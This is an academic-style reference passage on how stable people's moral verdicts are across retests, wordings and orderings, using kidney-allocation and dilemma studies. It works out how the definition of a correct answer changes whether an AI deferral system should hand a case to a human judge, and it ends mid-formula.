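Researchers who build AI systems around people's moral preferences usually ask participants to choose between two options, not whether to act or do nothing, as in sacrificial dilemmas. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether such choices are stable. They asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and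 twice in the second. They shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repeats less obvious.

They designed some of the repeated pairs to be easy and others to be controversial. One controversial pair divided the second study's participants almost evenly, with 53% of choices for patient A:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
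| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly work hours afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Boerstler and colleagues defined stability as the share of a participant's answers that matched the participant's more frequent choice. In the second study, average stability was at least 99% on the three easy pairs and 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% on the three controversial pairs. Boerstler and colleagues give the average instability on controversial pairs as 10–18% in one place and 10–15% in another. In their results for individual cases, instability ranged from 10% to 14% on the four pairs that divided participants as intended.

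These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 14% reversal rate on the dilemmas. Someone who chooses patient A eight times out of ten is "20% unstable," but two of their answers picked at random differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Applying the same calculation to the reported averages and their spread across participants gives a reversal rate of roughly 17–20% on the second study's three controversial pairs. That is somewhat higher than on most of the dilemmas but lower than in the hate-speech retest.

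Even so, most of the disagreement about these patients came from lasting differences between people. On the evenly divided pair, two people would disagree about 50% of the time, and one person would contradict their own earlier choice about 19% of the time. By the formula used for the hate-speech data, lasting differences account for around 60% of the disagreement here, compared with a little over a quarter in that data.

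Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. Participants took longer on average when they departed from their usual choice on a controversial pair (for example, 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on the evenly divided pair), and excluding quick answers didn't raise stability. The number of features that differed between the patients didn't explain much either, since participants were 99% stable on one easy pair that differed on all five.

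The best predictor of stability was how close the choice seemed to be for the particular participant. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature, then added up the weighted features to score each patient's priority. On controversial pairs, the gap between the two scores had a correlation of 0.43 with stability, meaning that people tended to change their answers more often when the scores were close. Some of this link may come from the method, because the researchers estimated the weights partly from the same repeated answers, and alternating between two patients tends to bring their fitted scores together. Still, the direction is plausible and agrees with the longer response times.

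The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. For an artificial participant that followed one fixed rule, models from different sessions agreed on 88.6%, so about half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions comes from fitting models to limited data. The gap between 79.6% and 73.4% is small partly because the researchers trained the models used to compare different people on all of each person's sessions, which made them less noisy than the single-session models.

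The main weakness is the small sample. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but analyzed only the 19 and 52 who had given at least 300 of the 600 answers. People who keep returning to a tedious survey may be more careful than those who drop out, so the figures could overstate how stable people are in general. Keswani and colleagues followed up these results in 2025 with a larger kidney study.

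### Changing the wording or the order

Retests repeat the same question, but psychologists have also changed how they present a case without changing anything that should matter morally. The best-known example describes two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. In the original experiment, 72% of participants favored a program described as certain to save 200 people, but only 22% favored the same program when it was described as leaving 400 people to die.

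*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments of this kind, with 49,564 participants in total. When different groups read the two versions, their average judgments differed by 0.50 standard deviations. Studies that find small effects are less likely to be published, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.22. If opinion follows a bell curve and half of people endorse an act under one wording, a difference of 0.22 means that about 59% endorse it under the other, while 0.50 would mean 69%. The typical effect is much weaker than the disease problem suggests.

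The order of cases matters too, even to professionals. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) asked philosophers and others to compare harmful acts with harmful omissions, such as taking someone's oxygen and failing to provide it. Here are the shares who judged the two equally good or bad, depending on which they read first:

| | Oxygen: act first | Oxygen: omission first | Vest: act first | Vest: omission first |
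|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 21% | 37% | 44% | 33% |
| Academics in other fields | 18% | 34% | 42% | 23% |
| Philosophers | 17% | 29% | 38% | 25% |
| Ethics PhDs | 20% | 29% | 38% | 17% |

Ethics PhDs showed no statistically significant difference on the oxygen case, but they had the largest difference of any group on the vest case. Philosophers' general principles also shifted. Depending on which stories they had just read, 62% or 46% said that killing one person as a means of saving several is worse than killing one as a side effect. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite these results, along with a 2015 study by the same researchers, as reasons to doubt that expert verdicts are more stable. However, nobody has yet given professional philosophers the six dilemmas a second time, and sensitivity to order is different from changing one's answer from week to week.

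Philosophers disagree about whether framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without further argument. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that most verdicts survive a change of frame. In one experiment about lying to sell a faulty car, 88% of participants who read about lying to a stranger first said that lying to a friend was worse, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton subtracts one figure from the other to get a 22% chance that the order determined a participant's verdict, and a 78% chance that it didn't. Across the published effects, the average chance that a verdict survived was 80%. Demaree-Cotton considers this good enough for at least provisional trust, and notes that the average leaves out comparisons with no significant effect, which would have raised it.

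McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups doesn't show how many individuals would change their verdict. If the new order moves some people toward a judgment and others away from it, the changes partly cancel. In the car example, the figures of 88% and 66% are compatible with anywhere from 22% to 46% of people changing their answer. Therefore, 80% is the highest survival rate consistent with the data.

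Testing whether wording changes a person's verdict requires showing the same person both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four kinds of framing and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. Such experiments also need a comparison with ordinary retests. On the six dilemmas, 14% of verdicts reversed when only the characters' names changed, so a similar share of people would answer differently under a second wording even if the wording had no effect.

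Framing effects probably depend on how difficult the case is, as instability did in the kidney study. Demaree-Cotton points out that judgments about the trolley case in which someone pushes a large man off a footbridge resist order effects, and that framing effects outside ethics are weaker when people hold strong attitudes. Most experiments use unusual dilemmas that few people have settled opinions about, so they may overstate how easily wording affects ordinary moral views.

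Other changes of presentation can matter more than wording. *Moral preference reversals* had people rate two acts: directly killing one person to save many, and indirectly killing one person to save a few. People who saw the acts separately rated the direct killing as worse, but those who saw them side by side rated it as better. A moderator who sees one comment at a time may therefore apply different standards from a doctor who compares two patients. Earlier questions can also affect an answer. In *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments*, Faiciuc (2025) gave 179 people the footbridge dilemma repeatedly while raising and lowering the number of lives at stake. Most gave the same answer throughout, but 24.6% changed theirs. Some of them switched at a threshold number, which is consistent, while others gave answers that depended on the numbers they had seen before.

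Some inconsistency disappears when people reconsider their verdicts. In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), participants initially gave different ratings to morally equivalent cases 62% of the time, and did so less often after reconsidering.

### How far "low" is fair

The stability of single verdicts on hard cases can reasonably be called low. Four of the six dilemmas had retest correlations below 0.70, and on controversial questions people reversed about one verdict in six. That may be acceptable in a survey of public opinion, but it is a high rate for deciding who gets a kidney. Verdicts on easy cases were much more stable, with almost nobody changing their answer, and averages over many related cases can be very consistent. Unfortunately, a deferral system is likely to hand over many of the hard cases. If it learned from people's answers, its predictions will be least certain where people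 disagree, and those are also the cases on which individuals tend to change their answers.

The short intervals matter less than one might expect. Rehren reanalyzed data from 127 people who answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire three times. Over two and a half years, 13–20% of their answers changed sides, depending on the type of moral concern, and over the following year 10–15% did. These rates are similar to the 14% and 12% for dilemmas over one week. If gradual changes in people's values caused most reversals, there should have been many more over the longer intervals. The comparison is rough because the participants and questions were different, and it doesn't show whether a person's verdict on a particular kidney pair would last for years.

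It is less clear how stable verdicts on real decisions would be. Participants in these studies had no stake in the outcome and may not have taken the stories seriously, so the survey itself could have caused some of the instability. Moral convictions that people already hold seem firmer. Luttrell and Togans (2021) followed attitudes on 19 topics in five studies and found that the more people based an attitude on morality, the more stable it was, although the effect's strength varied by topic. But few people have a prior conviction about whether ten years of life for one patient should outweigh two more dependents for another. Boerstler and colleagues expect that doctors and kidney patients might show a different amount of instability, for different reasons, but they didn't test either group.

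## What the deferral rule optimizes under each choice of target answer

The deferral rule compares how often the judge and the machine are right, so a developer has to decide what counts as right before training a system. For the two kidney patients there are at least four candidates for the target answer y:

- the answer that the consulted judge gives,
- the answer that another judge from the same population would give,
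- the majority's answer, and
- the consulted judge's stable view.

A fifth option is to accept any answer that a judge considers reasonable. Deferral researchers usually take the correct label as given, so the derivations below are original to this reference unless credited to a source.

Suppose 60% of answers to this pair favor patient A, and judges reverse their answers 16% of the time, as participants did on the Shark and Expedition dilemmas. The system has the 60% figure but no information about the particular judge on duty. It can either answer "A" or hand the case to a judge picked at random.

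| Target answer | Judge is right | Machine is right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The consulted judge's own answer | 100% | 60% | Defer |
| Another judge's answer | 52% | 60% | Machine answers |
| The majority's answer | 60% | 100% | Machine answers |
| The consulted judge's stable view | 91% | 62% | Defer |

The survey data are the same in every row. Changing only the definition of a correct answer is enough to reverse the decision.

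### The consulted judge's own answer

If y is whatever the consulted judge says, then P(m = y | x) is always 1. No machine can do better, so the system always defers. Minimizing the surrogate loss gives the same result, because the share for deferring is then 1/(1 + 1), or one half, on every case, and no answer can have a larger share. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) observes that the classifier becomes redundant when experts are nearly perfect, which applies here because the judge is perfect by definition.

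Adding a penalty c for the judge's time on each deferral makes the decision less trivial. The system should then defer when 1 − c is at least max_k P(m = k | x), the machine's confidence in its best guess about the judge's answer. This is Chow's rule for abstaining. For a given c, the decision depends only on the machine's uncertainty about the judge's answer, not on the judge's reliability. If c is 0.15, the machine answers when its confidence is above 85%.

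The rule also gives no reason to consult one judge over another. Ana and Ben, the moderators who disagreed about comment 1, are both right 100% of the time by this standard, and so is a moderator who clicks at random. The target makes sense only if the developer has already decided, for other reasons, to treat a particular person's answer as correct.

If y is instead the answer that the same judge would give on another day, the judge can be wrong. With a 16% reversal rate, the judge matches y 84% of the time. A machine that always gives the judge's usual answer would match y 91% of the time. The effect is larger with two different judges.

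### Another judge's answer

Let p_k be the share of judges' answers that are k. As with the two moderators, the chance that the consulted judge matches another judge, picked independently, is the sum of p_k² over all possible answers. A machine that always gives the most common answer matches the other judge with probability max_k p_k. Since no p_k is larger than the maximum,

Σ p_k² ≤ max_k p_k · Σ p_k = max_k p_k.

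Such a machine never gains by deferring. The two sides are equal only if all the answers people give are equally common, for example when everyone agrees or opinion is split 50–50.

When judgments split 60/40 between A and B, two judges match 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while a machine that always answers A matches a judge 60% of the time. The judge does worse because they answer B 40% of the time, and most other judges then disagree. For two possible answers, where p is the larger share, the machine's advantage is (1 − p)(2p − 1). This is greatest at a 75/25 split, where the judge matches 62.5% of the time and the machine 75%.

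The result depends on the machine being able to identify the most common answer, and on the two judges sharing no information that the machine lacks.

### The majority's answer

Now let y be the answer that most of the population would give. A randomly chosen judge gives this answer with probability p, the majority's share. Suppose the machine gives the majority's answer with probability a over many cases with the same split. Deferring helps only if p is greater than a.

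A machine that identifies the majority 80% of the time should therefore defer when opinion is split 90/10 and answer itself when it is split 60/40. Deferring to one judge helps less as people become more divided. One might expect the opposite from a system meant to pass difficult moral questions to humans.

Taking a vote among several judges helps, but each added judge helps only a little. When judges split 60/40, a vote of three gives the majority's answer 65% of the time, and a vote of five gives it 68% of the time. It takes 17 judges to match the machine's 80%.

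With two possible answers, this target leads to exactly the same decisions as the previous one. If y is another judge's answer, the consulted judge's chance of being right exceeds the machine's by

(2p − 1)(p − a),

which is also positive only when p is greater than a. The stakes are lower, however. At 60/40, the factor 2p − 1 is 0.2, so a judge who is ten points better than the machine at naming the majority's answer is only two points better at matching another judge.

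### How experts score against a divided panel

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, study how experts score when the majority's answer counts as correct. They model each answer as a biased coin toss. In this model, if 60% of doctors favor the majority's diagnosis, another doctor will give it with probability 0.6, so that doctor's expected accuracy equals the level of agreement.

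At 60% agreement, a doctor has a 98% chance of getting at least 50 of 100 cases right, but only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of getting at least 80 right. At 90% agreement, the chance of getting at least 80 right is 99%. At 50% agreement on a yes-or-no question, the doctor has the same expected score as someone who answers at random.

Elangovan and colleagues checked this against 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists supplied the majority answers, and three others read the same images. The three averaged 95% accuracy where the five were unanimous and 63% where they split 3–2, close to the 60% that the coin model predicts. The radiologists' lead over AI models was also smaller on split cases. In detecting medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the radiologists were 98% accurate on unanimous cases, while Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 were both 72% accurate. On 3–2 cases, the radiologists scored 67%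 and the models 62% and 60%.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement and comparing systems mainly on cases with high agreement. They acknowledge that more opinions make the measure of agreement more accurate, and a panel of five gives only a rough one. If five people answered yes-or-no questions by coin toss, the majority would always include at least three of them. On average, it would include 69% of the panel, and the panel would be unanimous on one question in 16. A sixth coin-tosser would match the majority only half the time.

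A deferral system is hard to train on cases that divide the judges, because the judges and the machine may match the majority answer at similar rates. Suppose that, on cases with 60% agreement, a judge matches the majority 60% of the time and the machine 65%. If their errors are independent, it takes about 750 cases for this difference to reach two standard errors. With fewer cases, the system could easily learn to defer to the judges even though the machine matches the majority more often.

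The advice to concentrate on high-agreement cases also suits radiology better than ethics. When the panel splits 3–2 on an X-ray, a later scan may show that the minority was right, so a low score can occur despite real skill, whereas no later scan can settle the kidney choice. Testing only the pairs on which judges agree would show whether a machine had learned uncontroversial priorities, such as not giving the organ to someone whose body is certain to reject it. It would reveal little about the contested choices that prompted people to consider deferral.

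### When the machine mistakes the common answer

If the target is another judge's answer or the majority's, deferring can still be worthwhile when the machine is wrong about what most people think. How often this happens depends on the kind of question.

Language models are very good at predicting the average opinion on everyday manners. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings of 555 behaviors in specific situations, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. Each of 555 Americans rated how appropriate 50 of them were on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's predictions of the average ratings were off by 0.68 points on average, and every participant's own ratings were further from the averages than that. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each beat at least 96% of participants, even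 when the predictions were rounded to whole numbers.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the participants, who gave their own opinions while the models tried to predict the average. Strimling and colleagues argue that a rating of appropriateness is an estimate of a shared norm, but people would probably have come closer to the average if they had been asked to predict it too. It is still the relevant comparison for most deferral systems, because they ask judges for their own answers and then score them against other people's.

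The models sometimes made large mistakes. Participants rated reading in church 6.43 on average, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.73 and Claude Sonnet 4 predicted 2.35. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people were thinking of hymns and scripture, while the models interpreted it as ignoring the service. Consulting almost any person would have helped on this question. Consulting a second model is less dependable, because the models tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60. GPT-5 was an exception on this question, as it rated reading in church too favorably.

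Models have made similar mistakes when choosing who should get a kidney. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) gave nine language models choices from earlier experiments with human participants. One experiment had 14 pairs of patients, who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Across the pairs, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, so a judge picked at random would match the majority 82.7% of the time. Most of the models followed the majority on age and drinking. But when the patients differed only in their number of dependents, Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the one with fewer, contrary to most people, so even an ordinary judge would be much more accurate than the model there.

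The models gave the same answer almost every time, so asking them again would seldom expose a mistake. But further training on a small number of human decisions often brought their choices much closer to people's. Mistakes about common opinion are therefore a reason to defer that may not last. Once a developer knows about such a mistake, collecting human answers and retraining the model may be cheaper than continuing to send the same kind of case to people.

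The machine's accuracy can also fall as people become more divided, which complicates the earlier conclusion about close questions. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum to compare the share of commenters who called the behavior acceptable with the share of language model responses that did. The two shares were close when commenters strongly agreed with each other. On the most divided dilemmas, they differed by about 0.34 for GPT models and 0.3 for a panel that combined several models.

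These figures don't show that the models misidentified the majority. If 60% of people find something acceptable and a model always answers "acceptable," the difference is 0.4, even though the model gives the majority's answer every time. Always giving the majority's answer is also the best way to match another judge. The more worrying finding is that, on the most divided dilemmas, models often defaulted to "acceptable" regardless of how people leaned. If half of the 60/40 dilemmas lean toward "unacceptable," a model that always answers "acceptable" matches the majority only 50% of the time, while a single judge matches it 60% of the time.

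A machine's good record on familiar questions may not carry over to new ones. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, 2026) collected verdicts and reasons from people and models on 500 moral questions. The models often agreed with the majority's verdict but gave different weight to considerations such as harm, respect and keeping promises. A machine that weighs those considerations differently from most people could reach a different verdict when they conflict. Developers therefore need to keep checking the machine against new human answers.

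### When the judge knows something the machine does not

Deferring can also help if judges have information that the machine lacks. Suppose judges can see the patients' ages, which the kidney table omits, but the machine can't. In half of the pairs that look like this one to the machine, A is much younger, and 90% of judges choose A. In the other half, B is younger, and only 30% choose A. Overall, 60% of answers still favor A, so the machine matches a judge 60% of the time by choosing A. But two judges now match 82% of the time in the first half and 58% in the second, or 70% on average, so the system should defer.

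If the target is the majority's answer, the judge's advantage is larger. The judge is right 80% of the time on average, and a machine that always says "A" is right only 50% of the time. But if the developer adds the ages to the machine's data and it learns the common answer for each half, it will be right 100% of the time. It will also match another judge 80% of the time, compared with 70% for the consulted judge. Sometimes the missing information can't be added, and Mozannar and Sontag give the example of facts that privacy rules keep from the machine.

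*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) offers a formal test for such private knowledge. It tests whether the expert's answer and the outcome y are statistically independent given the recorded features x. If they are, knowing the expert's answer doesn't improve a prediction of y that already makes full use of x. The formula Σ p_k² for two judges also relies on this independence.

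The test pairs patients whose recorded features are nearly the same, then randomly swaps the doctors' decisions within each pair, many times. If the real decisions fit the outcomes better than nearly all of the shuffled ones, the doctors were probably using information that isn't in the records. Alur and colleagues applied this test to emergency physicians deciding whether to hospitalize patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. They found strong evidence that the physicians used information missing from the records, even though a standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the physicians.

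Even when the doctor has private information, the rule keeps a case with the machine if the machine is right more often. Deferring would replace the machine's answer with the doctor's and lose whatever the machine got right, whereas a system that combined the two answers could use both. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), which applies a similar test to college advisors, adds that the test doesn't show whether an expert's action improves a person's prospects or merely changes them. For example, an advisor may know about a student's family emergency and still give bad advice.

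Both studies concern measurable outcomes. The judge's private knowledge is harder to identify on a value question. Some of it is ordinary fact, as when a moderator knows that two people trading insults are old friends, or a doctor knows that a patient's dependents have other relatives to care for them. These facts affect what should happen, but a developer could in principle record them and give them to the machine.

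Judges may also know the customs of a particular group. A regular churchgoer knows what people read during a service and how others react to it. This is a good reason to consult the churchgoer if the target is their congregation's opinion, and a weaker one if the target is the whole country's opinion.

Every judge has some special access to their own view, which a machine may know only from a few past choices. This gives the judge a large advantage over the machine when the target is the judge's own answer or stable view, but none when the target is someone else's answer, unless the two people have more in common than the machine can tell.

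Finally, some judges might see what ought to be done more clearly than others do. If so, their answers would be informative about moral truth. But the test by Alur and colleagues requires a recorded y, and nobody has recorded the morally correct choice between the kidney patients. A researcher could use a second judge's answer as y and test whether the first judge predicts it better than the machine's data would allow. This would detect any information the judges share, including information that ought not to matter. If judges saw photographs of the patients and favored people of their own race, like-minded judges would agree with one another more than the written facts could explain, and the test would count their shared prejudice as expertise.

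### The consulted judge's stable view

The remaining option is to count an answer as right if it expresses the consulted judge's stable view. The judge can then be wrong, but only by lapsing. Let q be the probability that any one answer expresses the stable view, and suppose lapses are independent. With two possible answers, a judge reverses when exactly one of two answers is a lapse, so the reversal rate is R = 2q(1 − q). Solving for the larger value of q gives

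q = (1 + √(1 − 2R)) / 2.

A reversal rate of 16% gives q = 0.912. The majority of three answers then matches the stable view about 98% of the time, by the earlier calculation.

| Reversal rate | One answer matches the stable view | The majority of three matches it |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Transplant) | 96% | 99% |
| 16% (Shark, Expedition) | 91% | 98% |
| 20% (Gas) | 89% | 96% |
| 25.5% (hate-speech retest) | 85% | 94% |
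| 50% (coin tosses) | 50% | 50% |

People who seem rather inconsistent are quite reliable by this standard. One lapse in two answers is enough to cause a reversal, so when lapses are rare, the lapse rate is a little over half the reversal rate.

A machine that has only the population's answers does much worse. If 60% of answers favor A and judges lapse 8.8% of the time, then 62% of judges must hold A as their stable view, so by answering A the machine matches a random judge's stable view 62% of the time. It should keep the case only if it can predict the particular judge's stable view more than 91% of the time.

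The rule favors the judge who lapses less often, so two equally steady judges with opposite views receive the same score. The steadier answer isn't necessarily the better one. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that two incompatible verdicts can't both be correct, and that without an independent check we can't tell which to trust. Asking the judge a third time may reveal their usual verdict, but it doesn't provide that check.

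The calculation relies on a true and error model from psychology. As *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* explains, such models treat each choice as either a true preference or an error. They assume that errors are independent and that preferences don't change over short periods. If a judge misreads the same sentence every time, the errors aren't independent, and the majority of three answers may be no better than a single answer.

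The calculation also fails for a judge who has no stable view. If the judge's answers are like coin tosses, three of them always produce a majority, but the next three would produce the opposite majority half the time. There is no stable view for either majority to match, so asking again makes the answer look more settled without making it more accurate.

A group's average reversal rate can hide people who have no stable view. Two groups could each have a reversal rate of 16%, with stable views evenly divided between A and B. In the first, everyone has a stable view but answers against it 8.8% of the time. In the second, 68% of people always give their stable view, and 32% choose A or B at random with equal probability. Two or three answers from each person can't distinguish the groups, because even with three, 76% of people in both would give the same answer every time. With four answers,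 3.8% of the first group would split two against two, compared with 12% of the second. Taking the majority of three answers raises accuracy from 91% to 98% in the first group. It doesn't help in the second, because the consistent people were already right and the others have no stable view to recover.

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether people who change their answers hold a stable view and sometimes misreport it, or have no view and answer at random. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked a two-choice question and repeated it a few questions later, in 53 surveys on subjects such as policies and political candidates. On average, 23% of respondents changed their answer. If all of these changes were independent lapses, each answer would match the respondent's stable view 87% of the time. If instead some respondents picked between the two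 answers at random and the rest never changed theirs, 46% of respondents would have no view.

The political scientist Philip Converse took something like the second position in 1964, arguing that many people had no real attitudes on major issues. Achen replied in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* that nearly all the inconsistency in survey answers came from vague questions and response categories. Hill (2001) extended Converse's model to include people who change their minds for good reasons, and found that random answering was not the best description of even the remaining unstable respondents.

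Jenke and King conclude that neither older explanation is sufficient. In four experiments, improved wording didn't significantly change how often people contradicted themselves, which counts against vague questions as the main cause. People also have systematic preferences on many issues, which counts against widespread coin-tossing. Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in human decision-making itself. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, likewise found a lot of random noise when they repeated eight studies in which people chose between options with several features, much like the kidney pairs.

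If Jenke and King are right, many judges fall somewhere between holding a firm view and choosing at random. Someone who would choose patient A on 70% of occasions has a real tendency, and the majority of three answers would match it 78% of the time. If someone would choose A on 55% of occasions, it would take about 270 answers to identify the more frequent choice with 95% confidence. No deferral system could ask that often, and such a slight leaning is hard to call a stable view. The formula would still count nearly half of this person's answers as lapses, even if they gave every answer with care.

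Even a firm view can change between occasions, and the formula would count that change as a lapse too. Zaller and Feldman (1992) note that answers from only two occasions aren't enough to distinguish a systematic change of attitude from random fluctuation. A developer who wants to target the stable view therefore needs more than a reversal rate.

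## Telling a change of mind from a lapse

Suppose a judge chooses patient A on Monday and Wednesday, then patient B on Friday. The calculation that assumes stable views would count Friday's answer as a lapse. But the judge may have spent Thursday thinking about waiting lists and now believe that B has the stronger claim. If so, a system that keeps predicting A would reproduce a view the judge has given up. But if Friday's answer was a slip, switching to B would copy a mistake.

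### Up to ten answers to the same kidney choice

Keswani and colleagues designed their kidney study to measure such changes. They recruited 1,410 people, of whom 1,227 passed the attention checks, and analyzed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five planned sessions. Consecutive sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. In each session, participants judged 60 pairs of hypothetical patients. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, so each participant judged each of these pairs six to ten times.

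Two of the six pairs were meant to be easy, with seven features favoring one patient and one favoring the other. The other four involved more trade-offs, with up to four features favoring each patient.

Like Boerstler and colleagues, the researchers measured response stability as the share of answers that match the participant's more frequent choice. (One sentence in the paper calls it the share that deviates, but the formula and the stated range of 0.5 to 1 rule that out.) Average instability was 6–20% and was higher on the pairs with more trade-offs. If everyone were equally unstable, this would mean reversal rates of roughly 11–32%. The measure makes indecisive people look steadier than they are. Someone who tossed a coin would score about 66% with six answers and 62% with ten, because one patient usually comes out ahead by chance.

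Keswani and colleagues also tested whether people's way of weighing the features changed. They fitted a simple model to each participant's choices in each session, then compared two sessions' models on 10,000 random pairs of patients. Their measure of model stability corrects for chance:

model stability = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the share of pairs on which the two models agree, and p_exp is the share expected by chance. If the models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.6. Model stability was slightly lower when more time had passed between sessions (correlation of −0.12).

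The two measures can come apart. A judge who starts to care more about waiting time may still choose the same patient in all six repeated pairs, while a judge whose priorities never change may alternate on a close pair. The researchers divided participants at the median of each measure:

| | Session models more alike | Session models less alike |
|---|---|---|
| Answers more stable | 147 people | 49 people |
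| Answers less stable | 55 people | 153 people |

Because the cutoffs are medians, about half of the participants count as unstable on each measure no matter how steady the whole sample is.

People with more stable answers used fewer features, and over the sessions they gave more and more weight to the one they considered most important. The 55 people with unstable answers but similar models used many features throughout. The 153 who were unstable on both measures also used many features, and their weights shifted the most. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these 153 people treated each pair largely on its own or were prone to random answers. This group answered faster than the group of 55, which fits the explanation of random answers.

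The correlation of 0.74 between session number and the shift in weights is weak evidence that this group's priorities changed. The shift is measured by adding up all the changes so far, so it would rise from session to session even if the weights only fluctuated around the same values. Some of the change in weights also comes from fitting a model to only 60 choices. In the smaller kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, this explained about half of the disagreement between sessions.

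Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability isn't just random noise, because people changed their answers more often when a pair was difficult for them, when they used more features, and when they took longer to decide. This doesn't rule out lapses, because a judge with fixed priorities who makes small random errors would also reverse most often on close pairs, where a small error is enough to change the answer.

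### Why the choices don't reveal the cause

Unstable people were harder to predict. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each participant's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, but that model made more errors for every group. Part of the gap is unavoidable. If someone departs from their usual choice at random 20% of the time, a system that always predicts the usual choice will still get 20% of their answers wrong.

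Testing a model on later sessions gives better evidence of real change. Among the 153, predictions became less accurate the more choices people had made since the training session. The trend was significant for models trained on sessions 1, 3 and 4, and fell just short of significance for session 2. For models trained on session 1, the paper's regression implies that the error rate rose by roughly four percentage points between the 10th and the 240th later choice. If people held fixed views and lapsed independently, the error rate would stay constant. But growing fatigue could also raise it, so the trend doesn't prove that people changed their minds.

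The same difficulty arises with people who came to rely more on one feature. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case their earlier answers are the better guide. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them by making the choices, in which case their later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues offer both explanations and conclude that researchers can't tell which is right from choices alone, even choices collected over many sessions.

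Asking people about their priorities only partly helps to tell a change of mind from a lapse. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The ratings were furthest from the weights fitted to their answers among people with stable answers, who named more features than they appeared to use. The questions also covered overall strategy, not why people had changed a particular answer.

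Existing training methods assume an explanation for a person's inconsistent choices instead of finding one. Some give more weight to the latest choices, which is appropriate if the person has learned something, while others are built to withstand noisy answers, as lapses require. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) lists human error and uncertain preference as sources of noise, neither of which covers a judge who is certain but has changed their mind.

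### Comparing answers within and between sessions

The true and error model can also help separate lapses from changes of preference. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, repeat each choice between gambles within a block of trials and again in later blocks. Under the model, true preferences stay fixed over short periods, so two different answers to the same choice within a block must include an error, but the true preference may change between blocks.

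For a question with two answers, this gives a simple estimate of how often people change their view. Let R_w be the reversal rate within a session, R_b the reversal rate between sessions, and d the probability that a judge's view changes between the two sessions. If the view stays the same, two answers differ with probability R_w. If it changes, they differ unless exactly one of them is a lapse, which has probability 1 − R_w. Therefore

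R_b = (1 − d)R_w + d(1 − R_w), and d = (R_b − R_w) / (1 − 2R_w).

Suppose judges reverse 14% of their answers within a session and 20% between sessions. Then d, the chance that a judge changed their mind about a question between sessions, is 0.06/0.72, or about 8%. Lapses would still account for nearly two-thirds of the reversals between sessions. Data like those of Keswani and colleagues would allow this comparison, because each repeated pair appeared twice per session. Their stability score, however, pools all the answers.

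The estimate has two weaknesses. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it, which lowers R_w and makes changes of view look more common. The estimate also counts a mood that lasts a whole session as a change of preference, even if the mood is gone by the next session. A developer therefore needs at least a third session to see whether the new answer lasts. In the study of six moral dilemmas, most shifts did not last.

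*MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020) extends the approach to preferences that drift gradually. If preferences drift, answers given close together in time should agree more often than answers given far apart, whereas the interval makes no difference if the inconsistencies are independent lapses. *The individual true and error model* (Schramm, 2020) estimates how often one person truly holds a particular set of preferences. Having more than one true preference may describe some judges better than a single stable view, since a judge could sincerely favor patient A on most days and patient B on the others.

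### Deferring to someone whose accuracy drifts

Deferral researchers have also begun to model people who vary over time, but they usually mean that a person gets better or worse at finding a fixed correct answer. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases that the radiologists correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their system should defer when

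P_t(m_t = y | x) ≥ max_k P(y = k | x),

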